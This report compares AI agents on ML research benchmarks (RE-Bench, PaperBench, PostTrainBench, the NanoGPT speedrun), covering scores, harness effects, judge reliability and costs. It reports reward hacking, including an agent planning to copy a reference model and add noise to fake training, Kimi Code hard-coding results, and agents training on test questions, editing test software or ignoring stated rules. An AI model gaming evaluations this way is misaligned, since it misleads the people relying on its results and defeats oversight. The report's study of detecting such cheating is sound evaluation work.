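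Newer results come from METR's run logs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* shows how often each model passed when METR converted its scores into passes and fails:

| Model | Type | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 62% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 12% |
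| o1 | Closed | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | 5% |

METR collected these logs to calculate time horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing, according to a fitted curve. METR put R1's horizon at about 35 minutes.

The pass rates are for single runs, so they can look much worse than a best-of-k score. Gemini 3 Pro passed only about a third of the time but averaged 1.04 when it had 16 attempts at each problem.

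Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025, had pass rates of 5% and 35%. Kimi's figure is equivalent to two passes in 41 runs, so its true rate could be several points higher, but chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. Smaller differences are less reliable. METR has often used different harnesses for different models, and GPT-5.3-Codex has a lower pass rate than the older GPT-5.

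The table doesn't include GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, the open-weight models that finished one medal behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the easier Kaggle competitions, so we don't know whether they have also caught up on RE-Bench. For a team deciding between a closed model and one of these two, the published gap is out of date, though it may still be roughly right. Testing each model with Google DeepMind's method would take 240 hours of machine time (24 two-hour runs on each of five problems), compared with 1,800 hours for a single pass through all of MLE-bench.

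### What the problems leave out

Best-of-k works only if the agent can start each attempt afresh and find out which was best. Parikh points out that many real tasks don't allow this. The moderation team's score requires moderators to judge 100 messages per attempt, so comparing 16 attempts would take 1,600 judgements. A company that can afford only one large training run can't make 16 attempts and keep the best. In both cases the agent loses much of the advantage it has on RE-Bench.

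Letting agents check their own scores also encourages reward hacking. The LLM Foundry problem requires the finished model's parameters to be close to those of a reference model. One agent proposed to skip the training and copy the reference model, which would satisfy the test perfectly in almost no time. It also planned to add small random numbers to some of the parameters to simulate training. Parikh's colleagues found this in the logs and regarded it as cheating.

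Choosing the best of many runs makes such cheating more damaging, because a run that cheats successfully usually scores highest. If 1% of runs cheat without anyone noticing, a set of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one such run, and a set of 64 has a 47% chance. METR looked through some of R1's runs and noticed no cheating, but by June 2025 it was reporting increasingly clear examples of reward hacking by newer models on its tasks.

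METR also cautions that seven problems are a small sample of AI research, and that each fits in a small, self-contained body of code. In 2024 it had put only limited effort into eliciting the models' best performance, and it expected better harnesses to raise the scores considerably.

METR responds to the criticism that the tasks are artificial by saying it built them as an early warning. It makes its tasks easier than the real work of automating AI research, so a model that fails them is unlikely to manage that work, though one that passes might still fail at it. Google DeepMind likewise considers a model with a low RE-Bench score unlikely to speed up AI progress much. It placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold even though the model had beaten the reference solutions on average. The company's bar for automation is whether a model could do all the work of any of its AI research teams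 at about the same cost.

Low scores can still provide this kind of reassurance about the open-weight models in the Stanford table, but no longer about Claude Opus 4.6, which passes nearly every time.

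## PaperBench: rebuilding published papers from the text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at OpenAI, gives an agent a research paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. The agent has to write the code from scratch and run the experiments, whereas RE-Bench gives every participant working code to start from. The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and cover topics ranging from language models to reinforcement learning. Starace and colleagues think a human expert would need at least several days per paper.

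Engineers often have to do this kind of work. The moderation team, for instance, might read about a training method that stops models from repeating themselves and find that the researchers never released their code.

The agent gets the paper, some clarifications from its authors, web access and, in OpenAI's tests, a machine with one graphics processor for up to 12 hours. It is not allowed to open the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden sites and gave a zero to the ten that had used them. The agent submits its code and a script that should run every experiment. The researchers run that script on a fresh machine, which helps them distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

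The choice of papers makes the task easier than replication in general. Starace and colleagues left out papers that lacked important details, needed several machines or relied on closed models. They contacted authors about 42 papers and used the 20 whose authors agreed to help.

### How a rubric becomes a score

Each paper has its own rubric, which the agent never sees. The rubric is a tree of requirements that divides the replication into small parts. Two research engineers drafted it, and one of the paper's authors checked it. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items at the ends of their branches, and an expert can check each one in under 15 minutes.

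There are three types of item. Code items test whether the source code correctly implements something, execution items test whether the script ran it, and result items test whether the output agrees with the paper. Only 566 are result items.

Every item either passes, scoring 1, or fails, scoring 0. The score of each branch is the weighted average of whatever lies directly below it:

**branch score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights**

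Here is an invented rubric for a paper which claims that deleting near-copies from the training data makes a model repeat itself less. The agent's code looks right, but a bug crashes the main training run.

| Branch | Item | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (weight 3) | Code deletes near-copies | Code | 1 | 1 |
| | Code trains the model with the paper's settings | Code | 1 | 1 |
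| | Training finishes | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| | Model repeats itself as rarely as in the paper | Result | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison model (weight 1) | Code trains on the uncleaned data | Code | 1 | 1 |
| | Training finishes | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| | Model repeats itself as often as in the paper | Result | 2 | 0 |

The main branch scores 2/5, or 40%, and the comparison branch 2/4, or 50%. The replication score is (3 × 40% + 1 × 50%) / 4 = 42.5%. Fixing the bug could raise it to 87.5% if the main model behaved as the paper claims.

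The weights reflect how important each part is, rather than how hard it is. Each paper counts for a twentieth of the average score, although one rubric has 1,963 items and another has 69.

### The same models in two harnesses

Starace and colleagues first ran six models in a simple harness called BasicAgent. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which has no command for ending the task and repeatedly prompts the model to take only the next step, and tested three of the models in it.

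| Model | Type | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | Closed | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 6.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 3.2% | – |
| o3-mini | Closed | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads o1 by about eight points in the first harness and trails it by about eight in the second. The standard errors are below one point, so chance variation between runs can't explain the reversal. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 again if BasicAgent had been changed only to prevent early stopping.

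In the harness that suits each model best, o1 ranks first with 24.4% and Claude second with 21.0%. This comparison is more useful for choosing a model than a ranking from either column alone, which would be misleading.

DeepSeek-R1 is harder to place because it ran only in BasicAgent, where it scored 15 points below the best closed model. But R1 was one of the models that often stopped early, and switching to IterativeAgent multiplied o1's score by 1.8 and o3-mini's by 3.3. Similar gains would have put R1 between about 11% and 20%. This range is a guess, since Claude's score fell in IterativeAgent, but weak elicitation could account for much of the open-weight model's apparent deficit in early 2025.

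### What the human score covers

The human baseline is 41.4% after 48 hours of work. It covers three of the 20 papers and is based on the best of three attempts at each.

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. The participants worked part-time and, like METR's experts, could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best attempt at each paper continue for up to three more weeks. One of these four attempts ended after 24 hours of work, so the 48-hour figure excludes that paper.

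On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. This appears to be an average over repeated runs, so the comparison favours the people. In 12-hour runs with IterativeAgent, o1 averaged 20.0% on these papers, while its best run on each paper averaged 25.6%. Using its best run on each paper would therefore probably have closed a bit more than a third of the gap between o1 and the people.

As on RE-Bench, the agent started faster than the people. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then mostly stopped improving, even when it had 36 hours. The people spent the early hours studying the paper and overtook the agent only after 24 hours.

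A 12-hour o1 run cost about $400 per paper. Starace and colleagues estimate grading costs using a rate of $100 an hour for an expert's time. At that rate, an expert's 48-hour attempt would cost $4,800, not counting the two attempts that stopped after a week.

### The AI judge

Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use a language model as the judge. For each rubric item, the model reads the paper, the neighbouring parts of the rubric and the relevant files, then marks the item pass or fail. If the files are too long to read at once, it ranks them by relevance and reads the top ten. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading costs about $66 per attempt.

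Grading an attempt in small items gives a much different score from grading it as a whole. When the researchers asked the judge for a single overall grade on one attempt, it gave 93%, but the score was 25% when it graded all 361 items of the rubric separately.

To check the judge, the researchers graded five partial replications by hand. The judge's decisions matched theirs on 83% of items. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong passes and wrong fails, was also 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.49. The F1 score was 0.94 for results items, 0.82 for execution items and 0.72 for code items.

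The judge is least reliable on code because it has to predict what a program would do without running it. Its mistakes on single items matter less if they cancel out over hundreds of items, but they won't if the judge tends to pass any code that looks plausible.

### Code that looks right

One pass through the 20 papers with o1 costs about $8,000 in model fees, plus the grading. Starace and colleagues therefore released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev. It skips the rerun and grades only the code items, which removes most of the need for graphics processors and cuts the grading cost to about $10 per paper. The invented attempt above would score 100% on it, because all three of its code items pass.

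Real attempts show the same pattern, as the scores for each type of item make clear:

| Attempt | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best of three people, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

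In its 12-hour runs, o1 earned more than 40% of the credit for code and none for results. Code can look correct to a reader and still run out of memory, mislabel its data or train a model that never learns anything. Agents may also write code for an experiment but leave it out of the script that gets run. Their scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, which is very short for training and comparing models. Even the experts reproduced few of the results in 48 hours.

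Code-only scores are a poor guide to full scores. For o1, the correlation between them was 0.48, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other.

Rerunning the code doesn't catch everything either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a project in which the coding agent Kimi Code hard-coded the benchmark results and added random variation to them to produce a score for each "run". Rerunning such a program produces fake results again. PaperBench's judge might accept them, because it doesn't see the source code when it grades result items. But it should still fail the program on the code items, because it would find no real experiment there. In another project, Kimi Code's program had bugs and didn't match the method the agent described.

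### Scores from 2026

The high scores that developers now report all come from the code-only version. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, labels its score "PaperBench (CodeDev)". LLM Stats' leaderboard page, *PaperBench*, repeats the score without that label, so readers could easily mistake it for a score on the full test, where people scored 41.4%. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, identifies the version it used in a note to its August 2026 results.

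| Model | Type | Moonshot's table | Qwen's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 47.1% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 63.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 63.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 72.9% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | – | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | – | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | – | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | – | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosted version of an open-weight model | – | 93.0% |

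Qwen3.8-Max is Alibaba's hosted version of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. The hosted version adds image input, built-in tools and a longer default context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The downloadable model probably scores about the same on a test of writing code from text, but Qwen gives no separate result for it. Like Kimi K3, the downloadable model is too big for a small team to run on its own machines.

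In Moonshot's table, the best closed model scores 9.4 points higher than Kimi K2.5. In Qwen's table, six months later, the best closed model scores 2.5 points lower than the downloadable model, if that model matches the hosted one. Reading the two tables as a trend requires care, because the developers may have used different harnesses and judges, and each had an interest in how its own model compared.

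Moonshot ran the two closed models itself. Qwen says it used BasicAgent with up to 12 hours per run, averaged three runs and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the code. It doesn't say who ran the closed models. Qwen also warns that some of Fable 5's results may involve fallbacks to a weaker model. If so, 88.8% understates what Fable 5 can do, though it may be a fair estimate of what a customer would get.

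A lead of 2.5 points is also small for scores this close to the maximum. A judge that wrongly failed 5% of correct items would score a flawless attempt at 95%, and Qwen doesn't report checking its judge against human graders. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark in the same table, Qwen3.8-Max scores 56.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 73.0, so the near-tie on PaperBench doesn't extend to coding in general.

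Contamination is a bigger problem now than when PaperBench launched. The code for almost all of the 20 papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned it in training. As with the Kaggle competitions, a near-tie on these papers may therefore hide a gap that would appear on newer ones.

The experts scored 72.4% on code items, which suggests that several models now write more complete replications than a PhD working for two days with a 2025 chatbot. The comparison is rough because it uses only three papers and a different judge, and because the experts were also trying to get their code to run. Neither Moonshot nor Qwen reports scores for execution or result items, where the experts struggled most.

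### Faraday, an agent that directs another agent

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a small model to replicate papers, including running the experiments. They took 100 well-known papers, blanked out figures showing results, and turned each missing figure into a task. The agent has one hour on a seventh of an H200 processor to reproduce the figure. When the original experiment is too big for those limits, the agent must design a smaller one that still tests the same claim.

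Falck and colleagues' agent, Faraday, is a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. It can hand programming work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the much larger closed model GPT-5.5. They trained Faraday by reinforcement learning on 242 tasks from machine learning papers and held out 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

The reward came from an AI judge, GPT-5.5, which had up to ten minutes to inspect each attempt and rerun code. It graded the attempt against a rubric that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for each task without seeing the original figure. The rubric covered the experiment, the agent's honesty and how closely the agent's figure matched the original. During training, the judge graded each attempt three times and estimated how much each step contributed, so that good steps earned more credit than bad ones in the same attempt.

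Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the held-out tasks, with average scores 6% and 8% higher than theirs. It also beat both on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those.

The advantage can come from stopping shortcuts. One task was to train a network to generate a regular signal, and the first training runs failed. When Codex, working under Faraday, began to set the network's parameters by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the answer and picked out a saved version that showed the desired result.

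How much Faraday's lead means depends on how reliable the judge is, and Faraday had many chances to learn the judge's preferences. Falck and colleagues asked people who had a PhD or were studying for one to rank attempts at the same task. The average rank correlations imply that the judge and a person agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 65% for two people and 50% for guessing. The researchers had chosen these difficult cases because their judge disagreed with a simpler one. In a separate test, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had picked cases in which the judge had already rated Faraday's attempt much better. The researchers say the test can't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

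Faraday relies on GPT-5.5 for much of the programming, so it is not an open-weight replacement for it. Before training, the Qwen model underlying Faraday did worse than any other agent in the study, including GPT-5.5 alone, even with the same access to Codex. Training taught it to direct GPT-5.5 well enough to improve on what GPT-5.5 did alone. Replacing the coding model with a stronger one raised Faraday's scores further, so a team that had to switch to a weaker one would probably lose part of the benefit.

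## PostTrainBench: agents that train small language models

A language model starts out as a base model, which is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This training gives it a lot of knowledge, but it may continue a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three main methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers; training on people's preferences between answers; and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. The moderation team's project is a small case of supervised fine-tuning.

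*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can train small language models. Each job pairs one of four base models with one of seven benchmarks, making 28 jobs in a complete set. The agent has ten hours and one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, to get the model's score on that benchmark as high as it can. The base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Two are Qwen models, and the others are Google's Gemma 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

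The agent can use the internet and any training method. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the program that runs the test, or substitute a different model for the one it was given to train. It must find or write its own training data and code, whereas MLE-bench supplies the data and RE-Bench supplies working code. This makes PostTrainBench the closest of the four benchmarks to the moderation team's project.

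### Ten hours with one model

Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach the Gemma model to write short Python functions. The untrained model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried it on. The agent searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises, wrote a training script, and added a filter to remove exercises that resembled the test problems. It then started training on about 203,000 examples, which was far too many for the time available. The training hit a time limit after five hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete.

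With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a shorter run. The trained model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing. The agent found the file, and the model solved 28.7% of the problems. Another round of training, on up to 30,000 examples, raised this to 37.3%. The model fees came to $4.62, while ten hours on the processor would cost $25 to $30.

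An experienced engineer would probably have timed a few hundred examples before committing more than half the budget to one run. But the agent recovered from its mistake, and from the loading error, without help.

### How seven scores become one

Rank and colleagues average each agent's scores over the four base models, then take a weighted average across the seven benchmarks. The table shows their March 2026 results for the base models, the best agent (Claude Opus 4.6), and the official versions that the base models' developers post-trained. "Examples in prompt" means that the base model had no post-training and its prompt included a few solved examples before each question.

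| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Base models | Examples in prompt | Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 22.7% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 22.5% | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench | Conversations about health | 18.4% | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 10.6% | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
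| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 9.4% | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Arena-Hard | Creative writing | 9.0% | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| BFCL | Function calling | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Weighted average | | | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

A benchmark's weight depends on how much the official post-training improved the score:

**weight ∝ 1 / (official score − base score)**

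Because of this choice, closing the whole gap between the base and official models adds the same amount to the total on every benchmark, about 6.2 points, even though the gap is 27 points on AIME and 84 on function calling. Subtracting 7.5 from the total and dividing by 43.6 therefore gives the average share of the gap that the agent closed. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of it, while putting a few examples in the prompt closed 24% without any training.

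### Why the first points are easy

Much of the early gain comes from getting a model to answer in the right format. GPQA's questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would score 25%, but the base models score 8.5% because they often give no answer that the grading program can read. Training a model only to pick a letter at random would add 3.7 points to the weighted average without making it any better at science.

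Function calling is the extreme case. The model gets a request and a description of a function, and has to call the function with exactly the right values. Given "book a table for four at seven", it might have to write `book_table(people=4, time="19:00")`. The small models can probably already pick out the four and the seven, but they lack the habit of writing only the call, which a few hours of fine-tuning can teach them.

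The models Opus 4.6 trained scored 5.1 points higher on the weighted average than untrained models given examples in the prompt. This one benchmark accounts for that whole lead, contributing 5.5 points. On the other six benchmarks combined, the untrained models did slightly better.

Rank and colleagues expected agents to get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. After that, the remaining errors are mostly failures of knowledge or reasoning. They think further progress will probably take reinforcement learning, new methods, or distillation (training the small model on a stronger model's answers). In March the agents mostly didn't try these. They all relied on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort on the data and settings. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after an initial round of fine-tuning,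 and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its jobs.

### The official models as a human comparison

The official models' 51.1% is not a human baseline, and the PostTrainBench website warns that it is not directly comparable with the agents' scores. The developers' teams had more time and computing power, since they could use thousands of hours of processor time and revise their methods repeatedly. But their goal was harder, because each official model has to hold conversations, write code, handle several languages and behave safely, while the agents trained a separate specialist for every benchmark. The net effect of these differences can't be calculated.

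The effect of the narrower goal is clearest in function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the Gemma model to 89%, while Google's official version scores 67%. An agent also raised SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, which Hugging Face had specifically trained to use tools. A specialized model like this suits the moderation team, which needs a model that does one thing, even if it might be useless for anything else.

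The Gemma result needs some caution because the same agent repeatedly trained on the function-calling test questions in other runs. Rank and colleagues replace the score of any run in which they detect this, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed their check. They also count a third win, in which an agent brought Gemma to 33% on the science questions, compared with 31% for the official model. With 448 questions, a two-point difference could easily be luck, and neither score is far above guessing.

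For a real human baseline, engineers would work on one benchmark at a time, with the same processor and ten-hour limit as the agents. All 28 jobs would take up to 280 hours, but we would learn more about an agent's value from just four or five of them than we can from the official models.

### Open-weight agents in March 2026

The open-weight models did badly in the first results:

| Model | Type | Harness | Score |
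|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Claude Code | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | OpenCode | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | Codex | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | OpenCode | 17.3% |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | OpenCode | 13.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | OpenCode | 10.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open-weight | OpenCode | 9.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | Open-weight | OpenCode | 7.5% |

All of these agents scored below the 18.1% that base models reach with examples in the prompt. On average, a team with only these agents would have done better to put examples in the base model's prompt than to have the agents train it.

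Most of the closed models ran in their own developers' harnesses, while the open-weight ones ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness that accepts models from many developers. As on PaperBench, the harness can change a score a lot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 12 points lower in OpenCode than in Codex, though Opus 4.5 scored no lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code. When both ran in OpenCode, GLM-5 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7.7 points, somewhat less than the 9.3 points by which GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6.

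The open-weight models didn't save much money either. Fees for using the models, apparently for a complete set of jobs, were about $170 for GLM-5, under $35 for both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, and $600 to $750 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 cost less than GLM-5 and gave a better result. Renting the processor for all 28 jobs costs up to another $840, whichever model runs the training.

### Later results

No agent has passed the official models in the results that *TrainExplorer* (2026) collects. But the scores are much higher than in March, and the open-weight models have nearly caught up. *TrainExplorer* takes the results for general-purpose harnesses from PostTrainBench's public data and adds results for harnesses designed for post-training. The last column below shows the weighted average without function calling.

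| Model | Type | Harness | Score | Function calling | Other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 92.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 36.2% | 94.4% | 31.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | Open-weight | ANDES | 33.4% | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Claude Code | 32.9% | 47.1% | 31.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Claude Code | 32.0% | 9.7% | 33.8% |
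| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | Claude Code | 31.7% | 47.9% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | Claude Code | 28.6% | 76.9% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Codex | 27.2% | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Official models | – | – | 51.1% | 85.0% | 48.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closes 66% of the gap to the official models, up from 36% for Opus 4.6. Competition mathematics remains the hardest part, and the models Sol trains average only 7.5% on it, about a quarter of the official models' score.

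Three of the recent models ran in Claude Code, which allows a fairer comparison than the one in March. Opus 4.8 finished 0.9 points ahead of Kimi K3 and 1.2 ahead of GLM-5.2. In March, the leading agents' scores typically had a standard deviation of about two points across repeated runs, so these three models are effectively tied.

Sol leads Kimi K3 by 4.3 points overall, but only because of function calling. On the other six benchmarks, Kimi is about two points ahead. Kimi scored 9.7% on function calling, a task that older and weaker models handle well. The reason is unclear, but runs that break the rules or produce no working model get the base model's score, so a few such runs could have caused it. Grok 4.5, a closed model like Sol, scored exactly 1.5% on function calling, the same as the base models, which suggests that none of its runs there counted. A team could lose time to failures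 like these, so they matter, but they don't show that Kimi is worse at training models. Epoch AI describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence, which seems too generous when one benchmark can reverse the order of two leading models.

The top result comes from an open-weight model in a better harness. *TrainExplorer* is designed to stop agents from settling on one method and endlessly adjusting it. Before training starts, an agent consults summaries of more than 300 research papers and lists methods that might suit the task. Other agents then propose, run and analyse experiments, changing one part of the process at a time so that they can tell what helped. The system changed its training objective or data source between 37.5% of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5% for GLM-5.2 in Claude Code. In tests on the smallest Qwen model, removing the planning stage lowered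 the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6.

The TrainExplorer harness added 7.3 points to GLM-5.2's score, more than Sol's earlier 4.5-point lead. If a team could use TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 but had only the ordinary Codex harness for Sol, it would score about 3 points lower on this benchmark with Sol. Sol might well do better in TrainExplorer too, but this comparison did not test that. ANDES, a tool that generates training data on request, made an even bigger difference to GLM-4.7, which had not improved on the base models at all in OpenCode.

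Some of this advantage may not carry over to other work. TrainExplorer's library covers mathematics, health, science, programming, tool use and writing, the subjects of the seven benchmarks. Its developers acknowledge that it may offer little guidance in specialised fields with few papers, and a discussion site's slang is probably one such field.

The collected results include no score for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's fallback to an Opus model could make one hard to interpret.

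### Scores raised by breaking the rules

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules, though nobody had prompted them to cheat. Most violations involved training on test questions, sometimes after disguising them as new examples. Kimi K2.5 once submitted an official model after its own training attempts had failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in one run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service, then did so hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could see.

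This is reward hacking, and more runs won't correct the error it causes in a score. Rank and colleagues used another agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, to check the code from each run for forbidden data or models. A flagged run gets the base model's original score. They also tightened the instructions after one agent edited the testing software in early runs. In March they reran some jobs for five models because agents had changed the template that formats the questions.

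In its audit of newly added agents, the judge flagged 23 cases involving five of them. Opus 4.6 had the most, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents seem better at finding ways to cheat, but the evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags, and Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5, so it had more opportunities to cheat.

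If stronger models do cheat more often, the comparison with weaker ones could be off in either direction. Suppose an agent cheats in a share c of its runs and the judge catches a share d of those. Honest runs score h on average, undetected cheating scores x, and the base model scores b. The reported score is then:

**(1 − c)h + c[d × b + (1 − d)x]**

Suppose two agents would both score 30% without cheating, a run caught cheating gets the base score of 7.5%, and a run with undetected cheating gets 60%. One agent never cheats. The other cheats in one run out of seven, the rate at which the judge flagged Opus 4.6, and scores 26.8% if the judge catches every case and 34.3% if it catches none. The two agents get the same score only if the judge catches about 57% of the cheating.

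Opus 4.6's own score may be too low for this reason. Eight of its 12 flags were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs, so the penalty would have cancelled two-thirds of its results on that benchmark. It scored 24.7% there, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.4%. If Opus had matched Sonnet on HumanEval without being flagged, its total would have been about 25% instead of 23.2%.

Cheating would have the opposite effect, and the judge can miss it. The rules make cheating harder to detect by letting agents read the test questions and run the test as often as they like. Engineers normally improve a model by studying its mistakes and finding training examples that address them. When an agent does this with the questions that determine its final score, it is hard to distinguish from cheating. Even an honest agent ends up choosing whichever version of its model happens to suit those questions.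 The moderation team could avoid the problem by hiding its held-out messages from the agent.

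## The NanoGPT speedrun: agents and people compared by money spent

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have been improving the same training code since May 2024, so an agent that joins now starts from code that skilled people have already made about 30 times faster. That makes progress much harder than on PostTrainBench, where the first points are easy to get.

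The model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Contestants train it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight H100 processors. The clock stops when the model's loss on held-out text falls to 3.28. Reaching that loss took about 45 minutes at the start of the contest and less than two minutes by April 2026, after 82 records.

Engineers who pretrain large models do similar work. They redesign the network, write faster kernels and improve the optimizer, the rule for how much to change each parameter after a batch of text. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the contest's third record introduced an optimizer called Muon, which cut the training time by 21%. The developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, later used Muon.

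METR warns that other tricks may work only on a tiny model. Contestants can also test an idea in under two minutes, while a company may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether a change helps its largest model. Like a Kaggle competition, the speedrun comes with its data and goal already chosen.

Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human contributor. *Aster* (2026), which describes one of these systems, reports a 1.6% speed-up for it, compared with 1.3% for Hiverge and 0.9% for Locus, two earlier systems. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR considers all four improvements real but fairly shallow, like many recent human ones. It doesn't know how many attempts failed, what the systems cost to run or how much people guided them, so it can't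 judge the agents' value from the records.

### Measuring an expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR published a test in which it ran the agents itself and counted the costs. Each agent starts with the code from an existing record and tries to make it faster. METR plots the agent's best improvement so far against the money spent on model fees and processor time. A second line shows how much improvement the same money would buy in human labour. The agent's curve tends to rise quickly and then flatten, so the human line eventually crosses it. The amount spent at that crossing is the agent's expenditure horizon.

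RE-Bench found a similar crossing, but measured it in hours. Dollars are a better measure when an agent can spend thousands of them on experiments while its model fees stay low. The method works only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. If an agent's curve stayed above the human line at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon, and hiring people would never achieve more on that problem for the same money.

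### What people charge for 1%

The contestants are volunteers, so METR had no wage data and instead interviewed two of the most active about six of their records. These records took about 142 hours in total, much of it spent on ideas that failed. Their speed-ups added up to 9.8%, which works out to about 14 hours for each 1%.

METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the code changes and discussion behind every record and estimate how long one engineer would have needed. The estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. But Opus's total for the six records from the interviews was 37% too low. One contestant had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a fairly small change, and Opus estimated about 7. METR therefore multiplied Opus's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

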